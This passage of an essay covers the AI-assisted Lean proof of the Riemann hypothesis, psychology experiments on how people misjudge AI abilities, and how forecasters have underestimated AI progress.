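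Alpöge was amazed by this idea, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted he had little mastery of part of the theory that the proof needed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, reports that Alpöge released only the code because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to publish an enormous, unreadable document. He had guided the discovery, but he therefore understood its strategy much better than its details.

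The proof quickly became shorter. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. This is less than half a percent of the original's length, so the length of a machine's first proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. Alpöge had suggested that the original would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out, but he later called this a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary.

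### What mathematicians can now explain

Mathematicians can already describe the overall structure of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three parts, which in simplified form are:

1. Take a weighted count of the primes up to *x* and subtract the value one would expect. Show that, on certain long stretches of numbers, the excess never rises much above √*x*. These stretches can start as far out as one likes.
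2. If the Riemann zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the excess would swing too widely to stay below this limit. There is therefore no such zero.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

The critical line is at ½, which is why √*x* (*x* to the power ½) appears in the first step. A zero at 0.6 would produce swings that grow roughly like *x*^0.6. When *x* is 10²⁰, *x*^0.6 is 10¹², a hundred times as large as √*x*.

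The guide describes the second and third steps as well understood. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step, which needs the chains of theta lifts. Attempts to explain that step in ordinary mathematical language have reached different stages. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and derives that inequality from thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the central bound unproved. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) goes furthest, with an account of more than 550 pages that follows Sernau's shorter arrangement. Liu describes it as complete and says that it relies only on the existing mathematical literature, not on the Lean code.

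Fukui had written, also in November, that nobody had yet set out the argument for human readers. Liu's paper now does so, but many people still have to read it, find the important ideas and look for simpler routes before the mathematical community understands the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Interest is high, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December.

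A readable explanation can also be wrong even when a computer has confirmed the theorem. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof of a different result, about the equations of fluid flow. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs didn't correspond, so checking the Lean proof didn't verify the written one. The certificate for Alpöge's code likewise doesn't cover any written account of it, which readers have to check separately.

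Machines may be able to read our proofs more easily than we can read theirs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had contacted Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

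### A counterexample that anyone can check

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by July 2026 with Anthropic's Fable model, is far easier to check. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*)

turns (1, 3) into (10, 3). It can be reversed, because from an output (*u*, *v*) one can recover the input as (*u* − *v*², *v*). A number called the Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. Here it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the map.

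The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. To confirm it, you can calculate the determinant and then check that two different inputs give the same output. Such a map can't be reversed, because you can't tell from the output which input produced it. A student who knows calculus can follow every step.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. This raises the interesting question of how anyone could have thought of it, which verifying it doesn't answer. Mathematicians could start on that question at once because the whole counterexample was short enough to examine. With the Riemann proof, they first had to cut 17 million lines down to something they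 could read.

Tao also compares results by how "digested" they are. In November, he used this measure to order three AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). A readable proof about fluid flow came first, and Alpöge's proof came last because it then existed only in Lean. The ordering reflects how far people have got in digesting each result, not how hard it was to find.

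Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that proofs used to be a good sign of human understanding, but no longer are when a machine can produce them without anyone understanding them. He proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have received it for solving open problems.

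### When experts have a reason to look again

Long before machines overtook them, people were producing proofs that no one person could fully check. Fukui gives the example of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees were reportedly 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all the computer calculations. The classification of finite simple groups takes up hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read all of it. Failing to understand a proof therefore doesn't show that a much greater mind produced it. But each article in the classification had a human author who could explain it, while Alpöge could not yet explain large parts of his own proof.

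Kramnik and Tao are also unusually well placed to understand a machine's ideas in their own fields, so their success is weak evidence of what most people could follow. In these cases, people worked out the machine's idea only after the machine had produced it, and they had good reason to study it because the game was won or the proof had passed its checks. The commentator who thought move 37 was a mistake could watch AlphaGo go on to win, but a diplomat who rejects a machine's advice may never get such a reason to reconsider.

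## Experiments on how people judge what machines can do

Someone who uses an AI system sees a few of its answers and has to guess how well it would do on other tasks. Such guesses about people are usually right. A pupil who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add fractions, since most people find fractions easier and learn them first. Human projection is the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for machines. Economists and psychologists have measured how far people rely on this assumption and how much it harms them.

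### Predicting ChatGPT's results in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, ran the most detailed test. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on the problems people found hardest as on the easiest ones.

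Then 222 other participants predicted these results for a randomly chosen person, and 911 predicted them for ChatGPT. Each participant tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved each one, with small payments for accuracy. Dreyfuss and Raux never mentioned AI to the group predicting a person's results, and never mentioned human test-takers to the group predicting ChatGPT's.

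| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of success | 64% | 80% |
| Prediction for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Prediction for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change for each extra point of difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| Variation in actual results that the predictions explained | 39% | 0.2% |

A problem's difficulty is the percentage of people who get it wrong. For each additional point of difficulty, participants' predictions for ChatGPT dropped by 0.32 percentage points, or about 26 points between a problem that 10% of people fail and one that 90% fail. ChatGPT's actual results dropped so little that Dreyfuss and Raux couldn't distinguish the change from zero. Participants expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

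Participants may have treated ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics, which would put it near the top of the everyday scale. The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people, but the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people gave predictions for them with almost the same slope as for ChatGPT, −0.35. The shallower slope for ChatGPT therefore doesn't necessarily show that participants partly understood how different it is.

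Participants also interpreted single results from ChatGPT as they would a person's. In another part of the experiment, they predicted how ChatGPT had done on one hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and revised their prediction. Success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised the prediction by about 13 points more than success on one that only 7% fail. After a failure, the prediction dropped about 5 points further if the problem was easy for people. This is sensible when judging a person, but ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no more informative about its overall ability than its failures on hard ones.

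Dreyfuss and Raux express human projection as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the machine = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the machine.

If λ is 0, people judge the machine correctly. If λ is 1, they assume exactly the same tasks are hard for the machine as for people. The model also assumes, as item response theory does, that people attribute all of a performer's results to a single level of ability.

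### When human difficulty is a good guide

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call human projection irrational, because people who know little about a machine need some starting assumption. Its accuracy depends on the machine. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, its results fell by about 0.3 points for each point of human difficulty, so the participants' slope of −0.32 would have been almost exactly right. GPT-4 got roughly 95% of the problems right, so its results could not fall much as human difficulty rose.

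No outside team seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and found that the models were more accurate on questions that people rated as easier. Models are bad at the reverse task, estimating what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models tended to underestimate the difficulty of exam questions and agreed with one another more than with students' results. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably better at this task.

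### Handing work to a machine

Human projection can lead people to assign a machine the wrong tasks. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used one set of problems that people solve 78% of the time and another that they solve 23% of the time. The AI solved both kinds 66% of the time. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a random person or the AI, and learned after each whether the one they chose had solved it. They then decided whether a person or the AI should do ten more problems of each kind.

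The best choice is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which yields an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving every problem to the AI yields 13.2, and giving every problem to people yields 10.1. Someone who thinks of ability as a single number will find the best choice hard to accept, because they expect whoever is better at hard problems to be better at easy ones too.

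Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants dealt with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Others dealt with a "black box". With Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box.

These percentages come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people also gave everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they made the best choice no more often. Many of them had misjudged which problems people find harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux told the second sample that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. People also expected less of the AI in general when it was a black box, though this didn't account for the whole difference. Giving everything to the AI was also a minor mistake, losing about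 one correct answer in 20.

Human projection can also make people give up on a useful machine. Dewey, a chatbot for parents, matches each question to a set of answers that people have checked, and sometimes picks an answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake than the second.

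Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot, followed by two useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make, and for the other half they were stranger. Trust fell 75% further after the strange mistakes. Offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen the strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so the strange mistakes made it look worse than it was.

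### Generalizing from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

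For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is compatible with the large revisions Dreyfuss and Raux found, because their problems all came from one subject. People think someone good at mathematics is probably good at physics, but conclude little about that person's knowledge of literature. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that participants changed their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. They were also worse at generalizing about language models than about people.

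Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can do more harm than a worse one if people misjudge where it works. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. A user sees that A is limited and gives it only ten arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The user sees B solve an advanced problem and trusts it with ten questions of each of the three kinds. B gets the basic calculus questions wrong and the other 20 right. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one loses $2, A earns $10 and B earns nothing.

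Vafa and colleagues used their data to estimate which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on those questions. When mistakes mattered a lot, GPT-4 could do worse than smaller models, because a short exchange with it made people overconfident. The researchers simulated these choices from people's estimates and didn't observe anyone handing over real work.

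People also seem to expect machines to be more consistent across subjects than other people are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. Participants who never learned the true scores put the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and the other person only 0.8 points above. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic, although actual AI systems perform very unevenly.

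### Do easy mistakes put people off?

If people judge machines by human standards, they should be less willing to use a machine that fails at something easy than one that fails at something hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected this result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but didn't find it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

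Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, people who had seen the easy failures lowered their expectations of AI more than those who had seen the hard ones.

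One explanation Anthis and colleagues suggest is that the pattern was easy to see. Participants watched ten attempts in order of complexity, so they could learn directly where the tool failed and had less need to rely on what people find hard. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on revising predictions, by contrast, participants saw only one result. If this explanation is right, people use human projection mainly when they have little other evidence, and a few well-chosen examples could correct it.

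People also erred in their bids. A buyer who cares only about average winnings should bid 45 cents for a tool that succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents for one that succeeds half the time. The actual bids differed by only 6 cents, and people who had seen the better tool bid far less than it seemed to be worth. Caution and doubts about their own ability to describe a diagram in words may explain part of this.

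### Predicting a machine's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict what a machine will choose when there is no correct answer. Participants made decisions in strategic games and about risk, sharing money, and whether to take money now or later. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the machine to choose much as they had chosen themselves. He and colleagues describe both errors in one formula:

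prediction = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (machine's choice − average human choice).

A person who understood the machine perfectly would have *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people invest $50 out of $100 on average, the machine invests $90, and a cautious person invests $20. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, the cautious person predicts that the machine will invest 10 + 25 + 10 = $45, half of what it actually invests.

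People who had used AI more were no better at these predictions. Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o, so the habit isn't specific to machines. It misled them less about other people, whose choices they predicted much more accurately.

A machine can be hard to predict even when its goal is obvious. In *Human control redressed* (2023), Kandul, Micheli and colleagues had 119 students play a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of other landings, by human players and by an AI, and guessed whether each would succeed. The human players usually steadied the ship above the target before coming down. The AI, which had learned by playing many practice games, tended to land outside the flags and slide the ship into place.

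The AI and the human player in the recordings succeeded equally often, but students who knew which was which predicted 70% of the human's successes and only 62% of the AI's. They predicted 66% of the human's failures and 54% of the AI's, where guessing would give 50%. Students who didn't know who was flying had nearly the same trouble, so the difficulty came from the AI's unfamiliar way of flying rather than from knowing it was an AI. The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI.

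### Judging performers better than oneself

None of these experiments asked people to rank two performers better than themselves without seeing any scores. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. A person can solve 60 of 100 problems, machine A can solve 80 and machine B 95, and both machines can solve all of the person's 60. The machines tie on those 60. They often disagree on the other 40, but the person can't tell which is right unless the answers are easy to check. The person can therefore see that both machines are good but has almost no way to see that B is better.

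Showing people the true scores solves much of this problem. Two thirds of the participants in the trivia experiment learned the scores after each set of questions, and their estimates of strong and weak partners improved quickly over the first four to six sets. But even after 16 sets, these participants rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above a person who was about equally accurate, according to Kelly and colleagues.

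Without scores, people judge a machine better if they know the subject. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with varying levels of French used a speech translation system. With practice, everyone came to understand the system's strengths and weaknesses better, but the people with the weakest French, who most need a translator, understood them less accurately than those with better French.

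People also struggle to tell when to defer to a better performer. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people took a test with an AI's help. The AI alone scored higher than the people using it, partly because they sometimes replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. Both strong and weak performers overestimated how well they had done.

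### Do users think AI is smarter than they are?

*The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that half of American adults were using language models by January 2025. Of these users, 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought them "a lot smarter". Another 18% thought they and the models were equally smart. The figures circulated online under the headline *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, which is wrong because the 49% is a share of users, or about a quarter of all adults.

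By contrast, about 71% of the researchers surveyed in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) did not consider current language models intelligent, and about 60% did not expect future systems built on similar technology to be intelligent either. When they could pick which items on a list of living things and machines were intelligent, more researchers picked each living thing, except amoebas, than picked any machine.

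The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. A user who calls a model smarter may mean that it knows more and answers faster, while a researcher may deny that it is intelligent because of how it works. Both surveys also came before the mathematical results of 2026. And the answer "a lot smarter" doesn't show how large a gap people have in mind, since it could describe a well-read colleague or a mind far beyond Einstein.

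### Exponential growth

To judge what machines will be able to do in a few years, people also need a sense of how fast machines improve. Many quantities in computing grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor in each period, and people are bad at imagining this. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat such growth as linear.

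In the classic experiments, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a formula for the results. If the true series grows as e^(*bx*), where *x* counts the steps, people continue it roughly as if it grew as e^(*βbx*). Typically *β* is below 0.2, meaning that people treat the growth rate as less than a fifth of its true value.

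For a series that doubles at every step, a *β* of 0.2 turns the doubling into growth of about 15% a step, since 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. Suppose someone sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and continues from there:

| Steps after 16 | True value | Intuitive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 | 512 | 32 |
| 10 | 16,384 | 64 |

When people estimate by feel, ten doublings seem like two. The formula describes only these estimates, not arithmetic, because anyone who notices the rule can calculate the next number exactly.

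Showing people more of the series doesn't help, according to the paper with the formula, but inverting the series so that it decreases does. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series, and that about a quarter of them got the numerical ones right. People might therefore judge progress better if told that the cost of a task halves every year than if told that the number of tasks a dollar buys doubles.

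Few people know that they need such help. When Cordes and colleagues offered participants help with the arithmetic, the amount people would pay for it was almost unrelated to how much it would have helped them.

Whether this bias distorts expectations about AI depends on how progress is measured. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extend straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly in a straight line. But if the index still relates to time horizons as it did at its launch, the same progress means that the length of task a model can complete grows about sevenfold every year. People could therefore extend the index trend fairly well by eye but would probably fall far short if they tried to extend the trend in task lengths. The bias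 leads to underestimates only while the growth lasts, and the experiments can't show how long that will be.

People therefore both overestimate and underestimate machines. They expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. They rated an AI above an equally accurate person, but lost trust in a useful chatbot after two odd answers. All of these machines were close enough to human level to fail at things that people can do. A machine far above everyone might make no mistakes that people could recognise, in which case they would have no failures to misread and would instead face the problem of telling machine A from machine B.

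## How well forecasters anticipated machine progress

Some people have predicted when AI would be able to do specific tasks. Once those dates have passed, comparing the forecasts with the results shows whether forecasters anticipated the pace of progress on those tasks. It can't show whether they are right about how far machine intelligence will eventually exceed human intelligence, because nobody knows that yet.

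### Early overestimates

The first forecasters expected too much. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, even if Deep Blue's win over Kasparov counts as taking the title. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

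I. J. Good, who later described the ultraintelligent machine, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with that of a human baby to cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. Yudkowsky drew the same wide scale of intelligence 46 years later. Good's date was still wrong, because it depended mostly on how long the lizard-level machine would take to build. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

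The early optimism probably came partly from researchers projecting human traits onto machines. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of the first researchers believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would capture the core of human thought. Chess is hard for people, and the researchers took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence, although plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

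The best-known quotations make early forecasts of machine intelligence look more optimistic than they were. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the article is full of errors. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% expected them to take more than 50.

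After about 1973, most researchers became more careful about forecasts. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast was almost certain to be right.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2016, 352 of them estimated the year when AI would have an even chance of doing each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, so the researchers showed no bias in either direction. They had correctly forecast 2023 for the history essay.

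The researchers' forecasts were unbiased but imprecise. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023) gave them a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The researchers did only slightly better than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.25, though Levermore's rounding method made them look a little worse than they were. When he shuffled their dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so they did know something about which tasks would come first.

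The "about right" verdict also applies only to near-term forecasts. In 2016, the researchers predicted that AI would first produce theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. In 2023 nobody could tell whether that date was too late, and Alexander counted the forecast neither for nor against them. Machines have since produced such theorems, about forty years earlier than predicted.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came before the median predicted date and none came after it. The researchers surveyed had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some milestones had already been met before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the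 researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable, such as a few for an easy task or fifty for a hard one, without having a particular date in mind. For an event that happened in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" would be off by one year if asked in 2016 and by five if asked in 2022. The data partly fit this idea. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept giving the same date. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138.

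### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute also recruited people who are good at it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the design of the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then debated them in mixed groups. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

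Four forecasting questions about AI had answers by July 2025. Three were about performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are those each group gave to the actual outcomes.

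| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

General progress in language models raises all four scores together, so the table is better evidence of one large misjudgement than of four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities would be valid only if the four results were independent, in which case the product would be about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts.

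Forecasters had underestimated machine progress before. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, organised forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters had thought progress as fast as it turned out to be very unlikely. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

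The tournament's participants were far too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

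The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their opinions about long-term risk, so the early results don't show whom to believe about the more distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts argued for months without materially changing each other's views. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour test was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

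Many participants may not have had a settled view. In a questionnaire after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, but about 38% agreed that such an AI would "arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference, which resembles the wording effect found in Grace's survey.

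### Thirty years that took less than two

The tournament's worst miss was on mathematics for school pupils, but AI researchers' forecasts were further off on the hardest problems. In December 2024, Grace's survey reached more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An American foundation had offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI solved the problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 and, with Alpöge guiding it, the Riemann hypothesis in November.

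The median respondent expected the milestone to take three decades, and it took 21 months. A median forecast doesn't rule out an earlier arrival, and some of the researchers must have named much earlier years. The previous survey, in 2023, had put the same milestone 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later, after rapid progress, the expected date had moved later, from 2050 to about 2054. This would make sense if people answer "about thirty years" whenever something sounds extremely hard but possible.

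The researchers surveyed in 2023 were better at predicting how quickly machines would improve once they could do good mathematics. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years and to solve a Millennium-type problem only five years later. The distance between a competent mathematician and one who could prove the Riemann hypothesis looks enormous to most people, but the researchers apparently expected machines to cover it quickly. Machines covered it in months, and the researchers' main error was about when machines would start.

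People with more information came closer, though not very close. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a standing panel of forecasters, gives the experts' median estimate in late 2025 as a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who writes about AI and is more bullish than most, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap is wide among people, since many excellent students never solve an important open problem. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the results. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

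Mathematicians seem to have been no better prepared. In the days after OpenAI released its solutions in October, the website Proofs and Prompts collected reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of the result about the zeros of the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find a favourite technique of his, along with two papers that use it, in the solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated to him. People who write in to a website are not a random sample, but djbinder also describes most mathematicians as shocked and disoriented.

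### Todd's scoring by group

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
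|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

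Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to favor the finding that nearly everyone was too cautious. But he reports his own errors, which are among the largest in the table. A more serious limitation is that 18 months of unusually fast progress will make bold forecasters look good even if their reasons were no better.

Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders also depends on what counts as a miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks prominent predictions only as right or wrong, and by September it had marked four of the five settled ones wrong. These include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code. A forecast that comes true a few months late is wrong under the Ledger's scoring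 but nearly right under Todd's. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, also on the list, fails under both. The Ledger's success rate of one in five means little, though, because it covers only a handful of predictions, chosen because they drew attention.

### Reading a curve as a line

Todd traces part of his error to the way he read benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. If progress is steady on that scale, the next equal step after 4% reaches 8%, but it is easy to expect a gain of only two more points. This mistake is a form of the exponential growth bias that psychologists have found in the laboratory.

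A score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. The odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, can. In item response theory, each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose that factor is two and a model starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49:

| Steps | Score if the odds double each time | Score if each step adds two points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
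| 1 | 4% | 4% |
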